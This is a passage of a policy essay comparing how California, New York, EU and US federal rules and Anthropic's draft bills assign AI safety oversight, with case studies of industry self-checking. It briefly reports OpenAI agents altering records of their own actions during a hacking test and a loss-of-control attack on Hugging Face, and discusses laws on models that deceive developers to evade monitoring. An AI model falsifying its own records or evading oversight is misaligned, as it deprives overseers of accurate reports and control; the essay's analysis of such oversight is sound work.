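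Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. A waiver would remove a real legal risk, but it would also let the largest companies discuss the pace of their work with less fear of prosecution. Officials could reduce that danger by attending the talks and publishing what the companies agree to. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released new models since the suit, which makes an effective agreement to stop unlikely but doesn't rule out an agreement to slow down.

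## Who decides what under existing and proposed rules

Readers can test the claim that regulation hands oversight to the leading developers by checking who does each part of the work under the rules. Overseeing a frontier model involves five functions: defining the danger, writing the safety plan, testing the model, judging the results, and stopping or punishing a developer that falls short. A company that performs all five regulates itself, and American developers came close to doing so until 2025, because little constrained them except general law such as liability for negligence.

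How much control a government delegates depends mostly on who judges the results. People fill in their own tax returns, but the authorities still run the tax system because they set the rates and can reject a return. A government can likewise let a developer test its own model without giving up control, as long as officials can review the results and disagree with the developer.

### Rules that require a plan

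Most AI safety laws use management-based regulation, a term that Cary Coglianese and David Lazer set out in 2003. To stop thieves from copying a model, for example, a management-based law would require the company to write a security plan and follow it, without specifying what the plan must achieve. Other kinds of law would require a particular technology, such as computers with no internet connection, or a particular result, such as hired attackers failing in 99 of 100 attempts.

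The approach makes sense when regulators know too little to choose the technology and can't reliably measure the result, which fairly describes frontier AI. Its weakness is that the government holds each company to a standard the company chose. An inspector can catch a developer breaking a promise to withhold any model that doubles a novice's chance of growing a virus, but nobody can catch it breaking a promise to use "appropriate" safeguards. Fines for breaking a plan therefore give companies a reason to write vague plans, unless someone has the power to reject them.

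### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which partly addresses Ball's complaint that older thresholds missed reasoning models. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

In *California SB 53* (2025), the state legislature itself defined a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

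The developer then writes and publishes a "frontier AI framework" on ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous and how it protects the model from theft. It must describe how it uses outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to use any. An earlier version of the bill required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, but the final law does not. The developer also decides whether its own results are good enough for release. It can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

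The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, but it cannot reject a framework or block a release. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation if a large developer breaks its own framework, hides an incident or makes misleading statements. That maximum is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

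The attack on Hugging Face shows how narrow the reporting duty is. Loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the July attack is not known to have hurt anyone. The best remaining argument for a duty to report would rest on a clause about models that deceive their developer to evade its monitoring. The clause excludes tests designed to provoke deception, and it applies only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents altered records of their own actions during a test designed to measure hacking, not to provoke deception, so the clause may well cover them, but a company's lawyers could argue otherwise.

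Alex Bores, whose campaign for Congress divided the AI super PACs, wrote New York's RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the New York bill was narrower than California's in one respect, since it covered only harm that was a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the text close to SB 53.

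New York's final law still differs from California's. It requires incident reports within 72 hours, where California usually allows 15 days, and it creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to assess large developers. Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations. The law takes effect in January 2027. But it contains no replacement for the ban, which would have let a court overrule a developer's judgement about its own model.

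### The European Union

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of California's, and the Act has no revenue threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore face the EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models but would not be covered by SB 53.

Legislators defined systemic risk broadly enough to cover large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The code of practice narrows this to four risks that every company signing its safety chapter must assess: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As in California, the company writes the plan and sets the level of risk it considers acceptable. It must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is no riskier than one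 already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified.

The European Commission can overrule the company's conclusion. Its AI Office receives the plan and a report on each model. The Commission can demand access to a model, run its own evaluation or appoint experts to do so. If that evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can require more safeguards, restrict the model, or order the company to withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million.

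European and California developers write very similar documents, but only the European developers answer to an official who can reject their conclusions. The Commission has held these enforcement powers for only four months, and they will have little effect if it can't hire people able to challenge a developer's evidence.

### The federal order and the accord

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, deals almost entirely with hacking. It directs agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". It also directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to "other trusted partners", the selected organisations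 that get it early. The order therefore doesn't promise a 30-day review of the version the public receives. It also rules out any reading that would create a mandatory licence.

Under the order, the government defines the danger and can do its own testing, which is more than California's officials can do. But the developer chooses whether to take part and what to do with the results, and the order doesn't require it to have a safety plan. Outsiders can't tell how well the arrangement works because the framework is confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump on 9 September to publish it. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reported that the administration was still refusing in November.

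The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six company leaders signed with Trump on 29 September, covers more risks and gives officials less to do. Its starting point is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", in words that the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduces. Each company promises four layers of control:

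- internal monitoring of what its models can do and whether they are aligned, including that they "do not hack" other systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks the monitoring
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's own board, which receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes problems

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", so competitors could be judged against standards that the six companies write among themselves. Competitors wouldn't have to adopt those standards, but they would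 have to explain publicly how they approach them.

| | Defines the danger | Writes the plan | Tests the model | Judges the results | Stops or punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Legislature | Developer | Developer; outsiders optional | Developer | Attorney general, by fines up to $1 million; no power to block |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Legislature | Developer | Developer | Developer; a state office also assesses it | Attorney general, by fines up to $3 million; no power to block |
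| EU AI Act and code | Legislators; the code names four risks | Developer | Developer and outside evaluators; Commission if it chooses | Developer first, then the Commission | Commission, by fines, restriction or withdrawal |
| June 2026 order | National Security Agency, for hacking only | Nobody | Government, if the developer agrees | Government rates the model; developer decides on release | Nobody |
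| White House accord | The signatories | Developer | Developer and an auditor it picks | Developer's board committee | Nobody |

On this evidence, the delegation claim is largely true of American rules, since developers write the plans and decide whether to release their models. But the state laws did not "hand over" these functions. California's developers already performed all five before SB 53, and the law took two away, at least in part, by defining catastrophic risk and attaching fines to broken promises. The charge fits the accord far better, because the accord leaves every function with the companies or people they choose. None of the five arrangements gives one developer authority over another, though the strongest versions of the capture charge imply that they do.

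### Britain and China

Britain's AI Security Institute uses government scientists to test models and reaches its own conclusions. But it can test a model before release only if the developer agrees, and it can't block the release.

In China, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers a chatbot to the public, and officials can refuse. A national standard sets much of the test, including a requirement that the model decline at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. Companies still do a lot of the testing, but the state sets the pass mark and makes the decision. Most of the dangers the standard lists concern political content, discrimination and privacy, not weapons or loss of control, although a non-binding framework from 2025 does discuss loss of control. China's rules show that a government can keep firm control over developers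 for reasons unrelated to extinction.

### The models that Washington withdrew

American officials have also used a power that none of the American texts above mentions. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump's order disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, then allowed them back on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

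Export controls normally govern which technology may go to foreign countries and people. Using them against Anthropic showed that the federal government can stop a leading developer without its consent, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies oversee themselves. But there was no public standard for judging such cases, so Anthropic's competitors had no rule to follow to avoid the same treatment. Anthropic was also already in a dispute with the administration over military uses of its models, so outsiders had no good way to tell whether the decision was based on safety or politics.

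Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thinks a government needs the power to take a model down first and argue about it later. But he calls this use of the power "terrible" and ad hoc, and says it damaged relations with allies and the reputation of American technology. He would prefer a formal procedure that a company could quickly challenge in court.

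### The bills in Congress

The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the sponsors drew it from a broader package, the Great American AI Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill sets duties according to a developer's size, including risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports. Developers would still write the plans, and outside auditors who meet federal requirements would check them.

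Some proposed federal rules would override state law, which is called preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a June draft that would have suspended state rules for three years, and quoted a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act would replace state frontier AI laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It would strengthen testing by adding outside auditors where those laws leave developers on their own, but it would also stop states from trying stricter rules.

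The Sanders–Casar bill would give nearly all of these decisions to the federal government. Congress would define the danger, and the new federal department would judge which AI systems pose it and stop them. If the department lacked its own testers, it could still end up accepting whatever evidence a company submitted, in effect delegating the judgment to that company, but it would have the legal authority to refuse.

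None of these bills is close to becoming law. As of mid-September, none of the 11 had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed before its new members arrive in January will expire, and its sponsors will have to start again.

### Anthropic's proposals in June and October

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* in June. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A small company that rents a lot of computing power once would therefore be exempt. Developers would write a safety plan and certify each year that they had followed it. They would also publish a risk report every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of the latest report,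 including any disagreement with the company's conclusions.

Four months later, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, described it as a translation of the June framework into legislative language, but the two differ on some of the most important points.

| | June framework | October draft |
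|---|---|---|
| State laws | Congress should override them only with rules at least as strong as the framework's, and only on the functions those rules cover | Overrides state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports; stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |
| Evaluators | Published standards, with licences, ratings, random assignment and shared funding as options | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves; the developer can pay them if the fee doesn't depend on the result |
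| Risk that justifies blocking | "Significant" risk of catastrophic harm after safeguards | Foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |
| Who can block | An agency, either directly or by suing | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it |

The change on evaluators bears most directly on delegation, because companies would choose their own unlicensed evaluators. In June, Anthropic warned about "evaluator shopping", in which companies pick the least demanding evaluator, and suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random. The October draft contains no such protection. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research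 group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

The June text includes an option, called "cabined discretion", that would weaken the agency's power to block. Except for procedural failures such as a missing report, the agency could act only if the developer's assessment or the independent evaluation had already found a significant risk. This would leave the most important judgement, whether the risk is significant, to private parties. Under the October draft, Commerce makes its own case to a judge, who does not have to defer to Commerce or the evaluators.

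But Commerce would have a hard case to make. It would need to show an imminent danger from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The judge would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Mowshowitz adds that the government's only source of information inside the company would probably be an evaluator the company picked.

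Under the June text, the agency could act faster if a danger was imminent, by imposing a temporary remedy or speeding up its lawsuit. The October text instead made imminent danger a condition for blocking a model at all.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Cimino conceded the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and said a revision would make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. But he defended a meaningful burden of proof as a guard against abuse, and pointed out that some members of Congress won't support any AI law that doesn't restrain regulators. Both points are reasonable, particularly from a company whose models the government had just withdrawn. They are better reasons for involving the court than for using unlicensed evaluators, who don't protect anyone from an abusive official.

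The draft's effect on another withdrawal like June's is also unclear. Stanciuc reports that the draft would bar every agency but Commerce from suspending a model. Cimino says it would not change export controls or other national security powers. If Cimino is right, the government could use those powers to avoid the new court procedure whenever that was more convenient.

Hashim says the draft has good provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research, but he considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Amodei's proposals, announced in June, included a power to block dangerous models. That power went beyond existing law and every proposal then before Congress.

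The company's position changed again within weeks. In his November essay, Amodei outlined legislation with five elements: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators with employee-like access inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing of all frontier development. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Authority over training would matter a great deal, because a government that can act only at release has no say over a model its developer keeps for internal use. But the essay gives only an outline, and the October draft shows that a company's proposal can change a lot when the company writes it as legislation.

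### Which texts name extinction

Of these laws and proposals, only the Sanders–Casar bill makes the end of humanity part of its legal test, in its definition of superintelligence. SB 53 and both of Anthropic's texts regulate catastrophic risk. European law regulates systemic risk, the June order regulates hacking ability, and the accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats alongside alignment. Several of these cover loss of control, which people who fear extinction usually see as the route to it, but they treat loss of control as one possible cause of a large accident.

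American frontier AI law therefore doesn't rest on extinction risk, whatever its supporters believe. A legislator who thinks the chance of extinction is zero could vote for SB 53 because a single laboratory accident might injure 51 people. The drawback of this low threshold is that a model that might injure 51 people is subject to the same reports and maximum fine as one that might kill everyone. Amodei's speed limits are harder to justify on catastrophic risk alone, since slowing AI that builds better AI makes most sense to someone who worries about where that process ends.

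### A dangerous model without an imminent threat

A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. Suppose outside evaluators test an unreleased model and conclude that there is a 5% chance that someone will use it within two years to make a biological weapon that kills 2,000 people. They know of no plot. The developer has read their report, considers the risk acceptable under its own safety plan, and wants to release the model next week. The expected toll from the release is 100 deaths, or about $1.4 billion at the Department of Transportation's value per life, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would support delaying the release if the delay cost less than that.

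Under Anthropic's October draft, the danger in this case meets every condition but one. It is foreseeable, involves a bioweapon, and would kill far more than 50 people, but it isn't obviously imminent. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) likewise describes the blocking power as covering models that "imminently risk" such harm. The evaluators' duty to alert Commerce within 72 hours also applies only to imminent risks, so the department might not hear from them in time. If it did hear, and petitioned, it would probably lose. States couldn't step in, because the draft would bar them from suspending a model on these grounds.

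A judge might read "imminent" more broadly. Cimino compares the draft with workplace-safety law, under which a danger is imminent if it could cause death or serious harm immediately, or before ordinary enforcement could remove it. Commerce could argue that releasing a model poses a similar danger because nobody can recall copies once they spread. That argument is stronger for a model that anyone can download than for one that the company runs on its own servers and can switch off.

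SB 53 has no imminence requirement, so the 5% chance would probably count as a catastrophic risk. At or before release, the developer would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment and the results, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. It could then release the model. If its framework had promised to hold back models like this one, the attorney general could sue after the release for up to $1 million. An employee responsible for assessing such risks could warn the attorney general with legal protection against retaliation, but the outside evaluators would not have that protection because they work for someone else.

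Anthropic's June framework would give the government more grounds to act. The evaluators have found what most people would call a significant risk, and that finding alone would let the agency seek a remedy. But the remedies fit this case less well. The framework describes models "as deployed", and the usual penalty beyond a fine is a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problem. It reserves restrictions on a model already in use for "extreme cases". The agency might therefore have to wait until the model is released before it could act.

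European officials could do the most. The Commission could act if its own evaluation had raised a serious and substantiated concern, without having to show that an attack was near. It could then require stronger safeguards or keep the model off the European market, and fine the company for refusing. But a week is very little time to evaluate a model, and the Act lets the Commission open a dialogue with the company before it orders anything. An order would also apply only in Europe, so the developer could go on selling the model everywhere else, and a terrorist outside Europe could still use it to make a disease that spread to Europe.

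## What happened when other industries checked themselves

Most American rules for frontier AI let developers test their own models or hire the testers. Factories, banks and aircraft makers have worked under similar arrangements for decades, and researchers and investigators have found out how often the checks were wrong.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 its High Court introduced a yearly environmental audit for factories likely to pollute heavily, because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution in the factory's air and waste water, and sent the results to the state regulator.

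The scheme's written rules were strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates, and a plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

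Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment on 473 plants around the state's two largest cities. A lottery put about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work.
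- Engineering colleges re-measured a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the colleges re-measured pollution at some of these plants too, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of the plants were within the legal limit for soot and dust, but the colleges found that 59% were above it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

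Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new rules cut that by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is probably because plants cleaned up where an honest report was likely to bring a serious penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power over 70% of the time when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but less than 10% of the time when the excess was less than half the limit.

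The evidence that false reports fell is stronger than the evidence that pollution fell. The estimated drop in pollution shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped. The experiment also lasted only two years, and colleges and auditors might have learned to collude over a longer period. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300.

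Because the researchers changed several things at once, they can't say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The researchers also argue that a fixed fee would achieve little by itself, since a plant that chooses its auditor can still shop for a lenient one. Anthropic's October draft bill has the same weakness, because an evaluator whose fee doesn't depend on the result still wants to be hired again the next year.

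### Banks that estimated their own risk

A bank has to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, to absorb losses. Before 2007, German banks needed the same share of capital for nearly every business loan. An international agreement, Basel II, then let them use their own models to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. A bank needed less capital for a loan when its estimate was lower.

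Supervisors had to approve every model, and a bank had to show it had already used the model for at least three years. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) covers 1,603 German banks. Only 45 of them chose this approach, but they accounted for about half of the loans.

These banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, as supervisors approved the models. A company might therefore have loans from two banks that both estimated its chance of default, when only one bank's estimate determined that bank's capital requirement yet. Banks gave estimates 22% to 29% lower when the estimates determined their capital requirements. For a loan to a typical borrower, that reduced the requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

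The estimates were also too low. Between 2008 and 2012 the banks' models estimated the average risk of default at 1.8%, while the actual rate was between 2.1% and 3.0% every year. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. They also charged higher interest on these loans than on loans still under the old rules, which suggests that they knew the loans were risky.

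Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud, and they found no sign that banks lowered their estimates for existing loans when the rules changed. The estimates were least accurate for loans made after the reform, and reported risk was lower at banks with little capital to spare. They compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Supervisors had approved the models, but many banks had more than 100 of them, with thousands of parameters, so a small bias was hard to detect.

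Mehta (2026) proposes a similar system for AI in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*. A model's training computation would be multiplied by two scores between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model can act and one for how many systems and people it can reach. Models with higher results would need more testing, audits and isolation. A developer that gave its model 0.4 for independence when an outsider would have given it 0.8 would halve the result. Mehta says the equivalent calculations in banking have proved useful. Under the proposal, a government coordinator would revise a model's result whenever its reach changed. The German evidence is a good reason to have someone other than the developer set both scores from the start.

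### The chemical industry's code

American chemical companies wrote their own code of conduct after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The industry's reputation had collapsed, and polls showed that the public blamed the whole industry. In 1989 the companies' main trade association launched the code, called Responsible Care, and required every member to adopt it.

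The programme included more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. Like the AI laws that require a safety plan, it let each company set its own targets. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could have met the waste-reduction requirement by using less office paper. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress every year, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

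King and Lenox used federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was and compared plants of similar size in the same line of business. The companies in Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable companies in 1990. Over the next six years they improved no faster than the others, and by some measures more slowly.

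The evidence that members improved more slowly is weak, because the gap is no longer statistically significant once the analysis controls for lasting differences between companies. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. The study didn't cover accidents, where the programme might have done more good. But it provides no evidence that joining made a company cut its toxic emissions faster.

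The whole industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period, so any member could have pointed to progress since Responsible Care began. King and Lenox had to compare members with non-members to show that the programme probably wasn't the cause, and they could do so only because federal law required both groups to report their emissions.

The industry later tightened the programme. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry's spokesman said that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now included outside verification. King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes need both clear, impartial checks and pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline their members.

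### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Under American law, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the final decision on a new aircraft, but it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer. Some Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, check on the FAA's behalf whether Boeing's designs meet federal rules. Boeing pays them and controls their careers. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* acknowledges that the FAA has long had an excellent safety record, so the arrangement isn't bound to fail.

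The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could automatically push the plane's nose down. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, bad sensor data triggered MCAS, and the pilots could not recover. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Investigators found that people inside Boeing had known about the danger years earlier. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot needed more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. According to Business Jet Traveler, an authorised representative raised concerns within the company in 2016 about MCAS activating repeatedly, but did not pass them on to the FAA. UPI (2020) reported that some engineers also objected to the design, and that managers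 racing to compete with Airbus overruled them.

The FAA made mistakes too. Its managers overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* blamed regulatory capture for the agency's weak oversight. Democratic staff wrote that report, but the Transportation Department's inspector general also found serious problems. The inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process but that the FAA still badly misunderstood MCAS, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*.

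Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the aircraft's certification complied with the regulations. The committee took this as proof that the regulations were inadequate, which is a more worrying problem than simple rule-breaking. Congress passed a bipartisan reform, and in 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA. Even after that, the inspector general doubted that the agency's oversight could reliably identify the next serious problem among Boeing's delegated staff.

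An AI developer's safety staff are in much the same position as Boeing's representatives. Requiring the staff to report concerns directly to the government would help only if someone there could understand and act on those concerns.

### The nuclear industry's inspectors

The usual example of self-regulation that worked is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American power companies set up after the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979. It sends teams of specialists, including staff from other companies' plants, to inspect each member. The political scientist Joseph Rees concluded in 1994 that the institute had greatly reduced the risk of accidents.

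The companies had unusually strong reasons to cooperate. An accident at one reactor could turn the public against all of them, and they competed with each other less than most companies do because governments regulated the electricity business. They were also few enough to monitor one another. A company that ignored the institute risked action by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant. King and Lenox report that the institute twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

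The evidence for the institute's success is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat or the German banks. All the nuclear companies belonged to it, so nobody could compare members with non-members, and federal oversight also became stricter after Three Mile Island. Rees may well be right, but the institute operated alongside a powerful regulator, so the case offers little evidence of how private inspection would do alone.

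Frontier AI developers are also few, and a disaster at one would damage the others. But they compete fiercely, and no American agency has standing power to shut down a dangerous model the way the commission can shut down a reactor.

### Examiners with a desk at the bank

Government examiners work year-round inside the largest American banks. They can see internal records and question staff, and their agencies can restrict what a bank does. In September 2026 Dario Amodei cited them as a precedent for giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that banks admit examiners only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can usually end their access.

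Examiners can be influenced even when they have legal authority. In 2012, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner it had stationed at Goldman Sachs. She said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about how Goldman handled conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied that her findings had anything to do with her dismissal, and a court threw out her lawsuit. Secret recordings she had made of meetings became public in 2014 and gave outsiders a rare view of supervisors discussing how hard to push a bank. Because this is a single disputed case, it can't show how common such pressure is.

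In Europe, a central supervisor took over the supervision of some banks from national authorities. Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022), in *Supranational Supervision*, found that it required banks to hold more capital than local supervisors did against loans to the same companies. Local supervisors had favoured larger banks, and the change removed that bias. The study doesn't isolate the effect of supervisors working inside a bank, but it suggests that government supervisors can be lenient with important local companies and that a more distant authority can correct this.

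Karpf thinks pay would make the problem worse in AI. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who sits beside its employees, does similar work and earns a fifth as much will probably apply for one of those jobs. If the evaluator earns as much as they do, the money may come from people who have invested in the company. A public levy on all developers could fund competitive salaries without giving any one developer control over the money. American law bars senior bank examiners for one year from taking a job at a bank they have recently examined. A similar rule could apply to AI evaluators, though it would make recruiting them harder.

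### The cases compared

| Case | Who pays the checker | Who chooses the checker | Does anyone verify the results? | Can a public authority punish? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Hardly ever | Yes | About 29% of readings falsely reported as within limits |
| Gujarat, new system | A central pool | Researchers, by lottery | Colleges re-measure a fifth | Yes | About 80% fewer false reports |
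| German bank models | The bank | The bank, which uses its own staff | Supervisors approve the models | Yes | Default risk understated by 22–29% |
| Responsible Care, 1990s | The company | The company, which assesses itself | No | Not for breaking the code | No faster improvement than non-members |
| Boeing certification | Boeing | Boeing, under FAA oversight | The FAA, in part | Yes | Known dangers did not reach the FAA |
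| Nuclear institute | Member companies together | The institute | The regulator can inspect | Yes | Usually judged successful |
| Resident bank examiners | Mostly banks, through fees | A government agency | The agency reviews their work | Yes | Mixed |

A public authority could punish offenders in every case except Responsible Care, yet several of the others failed badly. The power to punish is of little use to an agency that doesn't know what happened. The Gujarat regulator could close factories, but it received false readings. The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, but it did not understand the software.

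Whether the industry provides the money seems to matter less than whether a company can use it to get a better report. Nuclear companies pay for their institute and banks pay fees that support their examiners, but none of them can hire a more lenient inspector. The plants in Gujarat could do so until their inspectors were assigned by lottery.

Seven cases from five industries can't prove a general rule, and only the Gujarat study was an experiment. Researchers and investigators also have more reason to examine a system after it has failed, so the table may make self-checking look worse than it usually is.

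### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat reforms would suit questions about AI that a second team can check, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether its incident records are complete, and how often attempts to get around a model's safeguards succeed. A government could assign evaluators by lottery, pay them from a levy on all developers, and have another team repeat a fifth of their tests without warning.

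The lottery would work less well with few evaluators. If there were only three, a developer would have a one-in-three chance of drawing the one it would have picked. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but very few organisations can test a frontier model, and their staff often know each other and the developers.

Measuring the danger is a bigger difficulty. The limit for soot and dust in Gujarat was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a college could take a second sample from the same chimney a few days later. No instrument measures the risk that people will lose control of an AI system. Two honest teams can reach different conclusions because they gave the model different tasks. There would then be no reliable way to decide who had earned a bonus for accuracy. If the bonus depended on agreeing with the second team, evaluators would have a reason to report whatever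 they expected that team to report.

Banks and airlines also have failures to learn from. A bank that estimates a 1.8% yearly risk of default on each of 50,000 similar loans is predicting 900 defaults a year. If 1,250 borrowers default in the first year, supervisors can see that the estimate was too low. Suppose six AI developers each put their yearly chance of causing a catastrophe at 0.1%, when it is really 1%. On average, it would take about 17 years for the first catastrophe to expose the mistake.

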